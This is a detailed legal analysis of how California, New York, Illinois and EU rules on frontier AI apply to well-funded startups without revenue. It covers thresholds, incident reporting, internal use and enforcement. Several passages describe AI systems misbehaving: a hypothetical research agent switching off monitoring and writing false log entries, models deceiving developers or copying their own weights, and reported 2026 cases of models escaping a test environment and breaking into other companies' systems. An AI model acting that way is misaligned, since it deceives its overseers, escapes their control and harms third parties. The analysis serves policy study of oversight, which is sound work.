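California, New York and Illinois each apply two tests to AI developers, one based on training compute and one on revenue. A company that trains a general model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer and has a few basic duties. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has many more duties. A startup with $1 billion from investors and no sales could meet the compute test by training one very large model, but it would not meet the revenue test however much it spent.

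California acted first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the state's current text, dates from March 2026 and replaced a law with a quite different test. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two tests and adds a yearly outside audit. Long passages are identical in all three.

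### Duties and penalties

The laws deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of their developer or user.

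That list does not include faster AI research. A company whose agents doubled the pace of its progress would have a catastrophic risk to manage only if one of its models could foreseeably contribute to harm on that scale.

| Duty | 10^26 FLOP or less | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes, and none about its framework |
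| Publish a transparency report when it deploys a model | No | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | No | California and Illinois | California and Illinois, with an anonymous channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | No | No | Yes |
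| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs | No | No | New York and Illinois |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | No | Illinois |

The states differ more in their dates and deadlines:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Disclosure statements from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
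| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

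In all three states, a frontier developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York and Illinois can charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement.

These laws let states enforce large developers' own frameworks. California can already fine a large developer that breaks its framework, but the developer still decides what the framework contains. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the bill's last committee hearing, describes "a very light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. None of the three laws forbids training or releasing a dangerous model.

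The penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers. A startup that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and concealed an incident would break the law in all three states, but it would face no fine under any of the three acts. Prosecutors might try to use a general law against deceptive or unlawful business practices, since the acts leave other legal remedies in place.

In California, employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue even a small frontier developer for retaliation. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The court can order the company to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's legal fees. A company that has given nobody responsibility for these risks may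 have no employees who qualify. Employees who don't qualify would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations.

### A startup with $1 billion and no revenue

A startup that raised $1 billion from investors in 2026 and sold no products or services would not meet the second test, because money paid for shares isn't revenue. Even if interest counted as revenue, $1 billion earning 4% a year would bring in $40 million, less than a tenth of what the test requires. The startup's valuation isn't revenue either, even if it is $10 billion.

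The laws count the revenue of a startup's affiliates along with its own. An affiliate is a company that controls the startup, that the startup controls, or that is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. Alphabet has invested in Recursive, Discovery Loop and Mirendil, and if it controlled one of them, that startup's combined revenue would be far over $500 million. A minority investor is an affiliate only if it has control, which a single board seat would not normally give it.

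The statutes set no percentage of ownership at which control begins, so an investor with 30% of the shares and the right to appoint most of the directors might well control a company. New York and Illinois require privately held large developers to list everyone who owns 5% or more. These lists would help the states determine who controls a company, but a startup has to file one only if it is already a large developer.

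The second test also works with a delay, because it uses revenue from the previous year. If the startup sold $600 million of products in 2027, it would become a large developer on January 1, 2028, and Illinois would require it to start annual audits about three months later. But if Google bought the startup outright, the startup would probably become a large developer on the day of the sale, because Google's revenue from the previous year would count.

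Suppose the startup begins training a general model and plans to use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. California and New York would treat it as a frontier developer from the start of the run, since their definitions include computing that a person "intends to use". Illinois's definition omits that phrase but includes anyone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model, which probably has the same effect.

The startup would then have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It could comply with the rule on statements by publishing nothing about risk. When it deployed the model, it would have to publish a transparency report giving the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items would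 show whether the model is dangerous or whether the company has tested it.

The laws would require none of this if the startup used 10^26 FLOP or less, and the three real startups are probably still at or below that threshold. Even if Recursive had trained Flint on 100 trillion tokens, three times as many as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, pretraining would have taken 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.5% of the threshold. Mirendil-Base probably used less than a tenth of the threshold, and Discovery Loop has not identified a finished model. Mirendil's largest model is harder to judge because the company has not said how much computation its training takes.

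The laws also apply only to foundation models, which are trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A company could argue that a model built only to write and test machine-learning code is too specialized to qualify. That argument would be weaker if the model also ran agents that planned experiments and wrote reports.

New York's law is also limited to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A California startup that kept its model in-house, on computers outside New York, would have no duties under that law.

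### Models that a company never releases

Under all three laws, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other software. The number of users doesn't matter. If Mirendil offered a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to the invited customers of its Lor platform, it would be deploying the model and would have to publish a transparency report.

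The definition excludes sharing a model with a third party mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. Illinois also excludes sharing a model mainly so that they can research it. A startup could therefore send its model to outside testers without having to publish anything. This exception covers only work on the model itself, so a drug company using the model to look for new medicines would be an ordinary user.

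A company of any size can run a model for its own research without publishing a transparency report, because internal use does not count as deployment. But large frontier developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight, and how they review their safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively in-house. They must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the state's office must agree to it.

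A smaller frontier developer doesn't have to submit these summaries. It could run hundreds of research agents on an unreleased model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP for years, and the state might not know the model existed. The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois wouldn't reveal the model either, because only large developers file them.

The main exception is a critical safety incident, which a frontier developer has to report even if it happens during internal use. The laws define four kinds:

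- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

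Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that a startup may have to report before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a research agent running on the startup's own model switches off part of the monitoring software and writes false log entries to hide the change. If this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the startup must report it within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. But the startup is the first to judge whether the risk is materially higher, and it might report nothing because it decides that the agent was only trying to finish an experiment faster.

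If someone stole the weights of the startup's best model without injuring anyone, the theft would not be a critical safety incident. An agent's break-in to another company's computers would not be one either if it caused only minor damage and the agent did not deceive its own developer. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers narrowed several types of incident in the state's bill to those that cause actual harm, one of many changes they made to answer the bill's opponents.

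The definition fits startups that rent their models even less well. Deception counts only if it is aimed at the frontier developer and gets around that developer's controls. If agents running on an OpenAI model deceived the startup renting it, they would be deceiving a customer, not the frontier developer. The startup would have nothing to report, since the model isn't its own. OpenAI would have to report the episode only if it fell under another part of the definition, and OpenAI might never hear about it.

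### Models built on someone else's

Under all three laws, a model's total training computation includes "computing for the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and then keeps improving it with 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning every month. After six months the total is exactly 10^26, and any further training takes it over the threshold. If the company instead trains a new model from scratch, the count starts again at zero, even if the old model designed the new one. Small experiments used to choose a design and computing used to generate training data probably don't count, because the rule doesn't mention them.

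The wording is less clear when a startup builds on another company's model. A startup might download an open model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and add 2 × 10^25 FLOP of its own, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The result is probably a frontier model, because the rule includes the original training run and doesn't require the same company to have done it.

On the more natural reading of the California and New York laws, the first developer's computing helps make the model a frontier model but does not make the startup a frontier developer. Both laws define a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to reach the threshold. The startup itself used only a fifth of that amount. One could argue that the original run also counts toward the startup's total, but the definition refers to what the person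 has used, and another company used that computing.

The original company isn't a frontier developer in this example either, because it trained its own model with fewer than 10^26 operations. Under the California and New York laws, there could then be a frontier model that has no frontier developer. Nobody would have to publish a transparency report for that model or report an incident involving it.

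Illinois may treat the startup differently. Its definition covers anyone who trains a frontier model, or begins to, with enough computing power to reach the threshold, and does not specify that the same person must have supplied all of that computing power. The state could argue that the startup qualifies because it trained a frontier model. But the same argument would cover a small company that downloaded an open model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and fine-tuned it with 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold, and a court might hesitate to call that company a frontier developer.

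Distillation makes it easier to stay below the threshold, because a distilled model has its own original training run and the counting rule doesn't add the computation used to train the larger model. New York's first law dealt with distillation separately.

### New York's first test

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, applied to companies based on their spending on computing, regardless of revenue. It defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. The cost included only the final training run, at average published prices for cloud computing when the run began. The act's duties applied to a "large developer", a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training such models.

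The act also covered distilled models. If a developer used a frontier model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, and the training cost over $5 million, the smaller model also counted as a frontier model. But the company had duties only if it had spent more than $100 million on frontier models, so a startup whose only model was a $6 million distilled one was exempt. The rule mattered more for companies that had already trained a large model, since it stopped them from avoiding the law by releasing only a distilled version.

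The table shows how four startups with no revenue would fare under the two versions:

| What the startup trains | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, for $170 million | Large developer, with all duties | Frontier developer, with basic duties |
| The same model on cheaper chips, for $80 million | Not covered | Frontier developer, with basic duties |
| A $20 million model distilled from a frontier model | Model counts, but the company has no duties | Not covered |
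| Ten models with 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP each | Not covered | Not covered |

Recursive, the first startup, gained the most from the change. It could afford such a model with less than half of its $410 million cloud contract. Under the 2025 act, it would have had to write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions, keep detailed records of its tests, and add safeguards before deploying the model. Under the current law, it would have to report incidents, make truthful statements, and issue the short transparency report.

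The original act also treated internal use more strictly. Its definition of "deploy" included a company's own use of a frontier model, except to develop that model, to evaluate it or other frontier models, or to comply with the law. A startup that used one model to help build the next would probably have counted as deploying the first. The safety protocol had to cover tests of whether someone could use the model "to create another frontier model" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. This requirement was close to a test for dangerous automated AI research, and the current law has no equivalent.

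A company could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Reportable incidents included the theft of model weights and the critical failure of a technical control, as long as they gave evidence of a greater risk, even if nobody had been hurt.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature's leaders had already agreed to replace the spending tests with the $500 million revenue test, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment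 on March 27, 2026.

New York had a good argument for matching California, since a company that works in both states can use the same definitions and write one framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* still finds notable differences between the two laws. But revenue is a poor guide to whether a venture-funded company can afford to comply. A startup with $1 billion in the bank could pay for a safety team more easily than a company with $510 million in sales and no profit.

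New York could still require more of smaller developers through its new office, which can make rules to carry out the law and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. That power isn't limited to large frontier developers. For example, the office could try to require all frontier developers to send it a description of how they handle incidents. It could not change the 10^26 threshold or extend the penalties to smaller companies, because both are in the statute.

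### Changes to the laws and federal pre-emption

The California Legislature knew that its tests might leave out dangerous companies. It said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state might then need more legislation.

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend whether and how to update them. The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The definition of "large frontier developer" is meant to cover "well-resourced" frontier developers, a description that fits a company with $1 billion in funding. The department could therefore recommend counting funds raised or spending on computing, as well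 as revenue.

Its other instructions make the choice harder. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Startups usually announce their funding, which makes it easier to verify. Spending on computing is harder to check, and a company may not know the final figure in advance. The department must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards.

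The recommendations have no effect unless the legislature acts on them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covered, but lawmakers removed that power. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Either threshold would exempt a startup with no sales. The narrowed bill passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

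The agencies in New York and Illinois will also publish yearly reports in which they can recommend changes to the law. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 1, 2029. By then a startup founded in 2026 could have trained several generations of models.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey of frontier AI laws that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published in late October, includes no states other than California, New York and Illinois. It calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is weaker for startups without revenue, because these laws require them to disclose very little.

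Federal law could override all three statutes, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. This is called pre-emption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) proposed a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Had it taken effect at the start of 2027, Illinois's first audits would have been delayed until at least 2030. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

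Congress had not passed the draft by early December. The newsletter Transformer reported that month that the main bills then before Congress, including a revised one from Trahan, would leave stronger state laws in place. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the states' differing rules to survive the midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

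The White House has pursued pre-emption too. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed each federal attempt since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. An agency's rule can sometimes override one, but only if Congress has given the agency that authority.

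If federal law pre-empted these laws, the public would lose most of what they require from the large laboratories, including enforceable frameworks and summaries about internal use. Much less would change for the startups. Those with a model above 10^26 FLOP would no longer have to report incidents to the states, and those below the threshold already have no duties under these laws.

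## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test, so a startup that earns nothing can have the same duties as Google. Its duties depend on how general its model is, whether it has put the model on the EU market, and whether the model is among the most capable. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which is a tenth of the American states' threshold. But a company that keeps its models in-house may have no duties, however much computing it uses.

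The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the rules. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

### The tests and the duties

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. Generality is hard to measure, so the guidelines use a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video.

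A company with hundreds of millions of dollars can easily reach that threshold. Recursive's Flint would pass it with about 6.7 trillion training tokens, less than half of what Kimi K2 used. Training Mirendil-Base probably took at least 20 times the threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and the guidelines count code as text. A model that can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech or playing chess, doesn't count as general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP. If Mirendil argued that writing code is also a narrow job, the argument would look weak, because people use code for so many kinds of work.

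The company must also have placed the model on the EU market, which means making it available there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. It can do this by offering the model as a download, through a cloud service or inside a chatbot, or by copying it onto a customer's own computers. The company can be based anywhere. If Europeans can download Flint, Recursive has placed it on the EU market even though it is free.

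The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks that come with the most advanced abilities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out what providers must do at each stage. (A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.)

| Model on the EU market | What the provider must do |
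|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Keep technical documentation for the AI Office; give information to companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data; appoint a representative in the EU if based elsewhere |
| General-purpose model that is free and open-source, without systemic risk | Have a copyright policy and publish the summary of the training data |
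| General-purpose model with systemic risk, open-source or not | Everything in the first row, and also notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack |

Recursive would have to meet only the two duties in the middle row if it publishes Flint's weights and basic information about the model, and if the license lets anyone use, change and share it. A research-only license would not be enough.

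The EU's reporting duty is broader than the one in the American state laws. The AI Office considers it a serious incident if someone steals a model's weights or if a model copies its own weights out of the company. Under the state laws, a theft counts only if it leads to death or injury.

### When a company must notify the Commission

A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the deadline can fall before training begins. A startup planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a model it will sell in Europe should estimate the total before the run starts, then send the Commission the estimate and explain how it was calculated. The guidelines allow the estimate to be off by up to 30%.

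If the startup instead plans a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it doesn't have to notify anyone yet, but it has to keep track of the compute it uses. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and anything the same company later builds from it counts as the same model. Mirendil would therefore add together the compute for Mirendil-Base and Fern. The larger Mirendil-Base-XL would have its own total if Mirendil trained it from scratch.

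A company can argue in its notification that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It has to supply the evidence, such as test scores or forecasts, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Good safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. But the standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, and a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP is now far from the largest. A startup that used ordinary methods to train such a model would have a fair chance of winning this argument. It would be harder to win for a startup that had found much better methods, because its model might perform like one trained with far more computing.

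### Which experiments count

Under the European Commission's guidelines, companies should count toward this threshold all the computing that contributes to a model's abilities. That includes generating private training data, even the samples the company throws away. It doesn't include testing the finished model or training a larger model that the company distills into a smaller one.

Computing used for exploratory research is also left out if it improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", as when experiments lead to more efficient training. This condition could matter a great deal at a startup that automates research, where agents may read the results, draw the lessons and write the improved training code themselves.

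In the earlier example, Recursive divides 3 × 10^26 FLOP among its agents, small experiments and ten larger models. If only the final training counts, every model is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the agents' work and experiments also count, and the company divides their compute equally among the ten models, each model's total is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold.

On a literal reading, the more completely a company automates its research, the more of its computing it has to count. None of the American state laws has a rule like that. The Commission probably didn't intend this effect. It wrote the guidelines in 2025, when people still did most of the research, and it says the list of exceptions may change as technology evolves. A startup could also argue that a person still directs the agents and learns from them.

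### Models below 10^25 FLOP

The 10^25 figure only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A model below it that matches the most advanced models also counts as having systemic risk, and its provider has to assess and reduce that risk without waiting for a decision. But the duty to notify the Commission depends on the computing thresholds, so a startup with an unusually efficient model might be the only one to know that the model had reached this level.

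The Commission can settle the matter by designating the model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if it finds that the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The European Union's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists factors that include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the computing used for training, which the Commission can also infer from the cost, time or energy of training. A recital (an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble) reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* adds the number of users, how autonomous and scalable the model is, and what tools it can use.

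None of these criteria sets a minimum for revenue or computing, so the Commission could designate a startup because of a single efficient model. The criteria on autonomy, scalability and tools also fit research agents well. If Mirendil offered Fern to European customers on its agent platform, the Commission could take the agents into account.

The harder condition to meet is matching the most advanced models. Magic's V5 was very efficient but well behind GPT-6 Astra in mathematics, so it is doubtful that a similar model would qualify. A designated company's new duties begin the day the Commission informs it, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

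The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025. It doesn't seem to have done so, though this is based only on a search of news coverage from June to early December 2026. This power is more likely to cover a startup that has released a strong model than one that keeps its best model in-house, because the Act's definition excludes models still in research and development.

### Research before release

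The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing them on the market. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes in its guide *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that a separate article also takes such work out of the Act's scope. These exclusions could exempt nearly everything done by a company whose business is research.

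Under Recital 97, the duties don't apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The guidelines conclude from this that a company can place a model on the market by using it internally, if that use is essential to a product or service or affects the rights of people in the EU.

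This is how the rules would probably apply to a startup in California:

| What the startup does with its model | Has it placed the model on the EU market? |
|---|---|
| Uses it only for its own research and has no European customers | Probably not |
| Posts it online as a free download that Europeans can get | Yes |
| Lets one invited company in Germany use it | Yes, if it does so as part of its business |
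| Supplies it to an American company that builds it into a product sold in Europe | Yes, unless the startup has clearly ruled out use in the EU |
| Uses it to design a second model, which it sells in Europe | Yes for the second model; disputed for the first |

If the startup has ruled out use in the EU and the American company sells the product there anyway, the American company becomes the model's provider.

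The last case in the table is the most important one for automated research. Suppose Discovery Loop uses one model to design another and sells only the second in Europe. The rules probably don't cover the first model, because designing a product is different from providing it, and customers could use the second model even if the company had deleted the first. The research exemption also supports this reading. Someone could still argue that the first model was essential to the product, since without it there would be nothing to sell. The argument for covering it would be much stronger if the company still used it to serve customers, for instance by having it plan their experiments.

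Lawyers disagree about how far the exemption goes. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), there is a structural gap, because the duties depend on a model being placed on the market, and the models that escaped during tests in the summer of 2026 were still in development.

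The best-known of those escapes happened in July, when OpenAI models got out of a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that it was unclear how enforcement would apply to the break-in, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report it, but that the reporting rule may not cover future incidents.

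A startup that planned to sell the model in Europe would have a weaker claim to the exemption. Under the guidelines, providers should manage systemic risk from the start of pretraining, and according to the European Commission's FAQ, the duty to notify covers models that companies intend to place on the EU market. A startup with no such plans can train a model with 10^26 FLOP and run research agents on it for years without notifying the Commission. If it later decided to release the model in Europe, the duties would apply from then on, but the riskiest research might already be over.

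### Building on another company's model

A startup that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission says the modification must use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The table applies this threshold to startups that release their modified models in Europe, using the pretraining estimates given earlier for Arcee Trinity Large and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last model in the table is hypothetical.

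| Original model | A third of its computing | Startup adds | Is the startup a provider? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large, 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 | Yes | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 | No | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | Yes | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| An open model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | No | 6.4 × 10^25 |

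If the startup modifies Trinity, it has the ordinary duties, and its documentation needs to cover only its changes. If it adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training to DeepSeek's model, it becomes the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP, because the guidelines include the compute used to train any weights a developer starts from. It would then have to notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties.

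The smaller change to DeepSeek's model reveals a gap in the rules. Total training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, but the startup has added only about 5%, so it is not a provider. DeepSeek's own version is still below the threshold, and DeepSeek did not make the startup's changes. Unless the Commission stepped in, nobody would have to manage the combined model's systemic risk. California's and New York's laws have a similar gap at 10^26 FLOP.

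The threshold is relative to the computing used to train the original model, so a startup that starts from a bigger model can do more without becoming a provider. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computing. Mind Lab's changes to GLM-5.1 would probably come to far less than the one-third threshold, and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently reach it. But a small, well-chosen addition can matter more than its size suggests, as Mercor's gains on office work showed. The guidelines' underlying test is whether the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, so the Commission could still try to hold a startup responsible for a small change with a large effect.

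If the startup can't find out or estimate how much computing went into the original, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, when the original has systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. That much computing would cost less than $100,000, so the startup has good reason to estimate the original's computing if it can.

### The Code of Practice

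The Act states its duties in general terms. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a voluntary code, written by independent experts, that companies can follow to show they meet those duties. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, though others may adopt it.

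Twenty-one organizations had signed the code of practice by September 2026. Eight of them had also signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other thirteen were AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Recursive, Discovery Loop, Mirendil and Magic were not on the list.

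Joining the Code is much simpler than joining the Seoul commitments, because a provider only has to fill in a form and email it to the AI Office. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code and may take that into account when it sets a fine. Providers that don't sign have to explain how they comply by other means, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

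Signatories of the safety chapter write a safety framework, much like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and report to the AI Office on each model they release. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The chapter covers automated AI research more directly than the Seoul text does, because it lists it among the abilities companies should consider when they look for risks, but it doesn't limit how far a company may automate its research.

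The chapter also covers who is responsible for risk inside the company. According to the European Commission's report on this part of the Code, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. It must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for these jobs. At a company as small as Discovery Loop, some of the people doing these jobs would probably also build the models, which would make independent assurance difficult.

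For a model that a company has released in Europe, managing risk throughout the model's life includes managing risk from the company's own use of it. But the Code doesn't extend to models outside the Act. The law firm Paul Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the Code is meant to help companies meet existing duties without adding new ones. A research model that never reaches the EU market is therefore outside both the Act and the Code, unless the startup chooses to apply the Code.

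Small and medium-sized companies can comply in simpler ways and ask the AI Office for help. The EU usually defines such a company as one with fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in annual sales or no more than €43 million in assets. A startup with 43 employees, no sales and $1 billion in the bank can therefore qualify, as long as larger companies don't own too much of it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

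The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or recall it from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a startup without revenue, the maximum is €15 million. That is a small part of $1 billion, but California, New York and Illinois cannot fine such a company at all under their AI laws.

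The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but the Commission has not published the list. Recursive and Mirendil are unlikely to be on it, because they didn't announce their first models until October.

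In September, a Commission spokesman said AI companies needed to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into other organizations' systems. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the investigation as the first test of the rules. In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

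The AI Office has begun to follow the automation of AI research and development too, and covered it in a November 16 briefing to the Act's advisory forum on recent developments. It has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing and test results for itself. A startup that estimates its model's training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to notify anyone, and the AI Office may have no reason to look more closely. The office may learn of violations through its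 new whistleblower tool, which lets people who work with AI providers report them in confidence.

The EU has already amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028 (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The package also banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, effective December 2, 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force*, 2026). Neither change affects the tests for general-purpose models.

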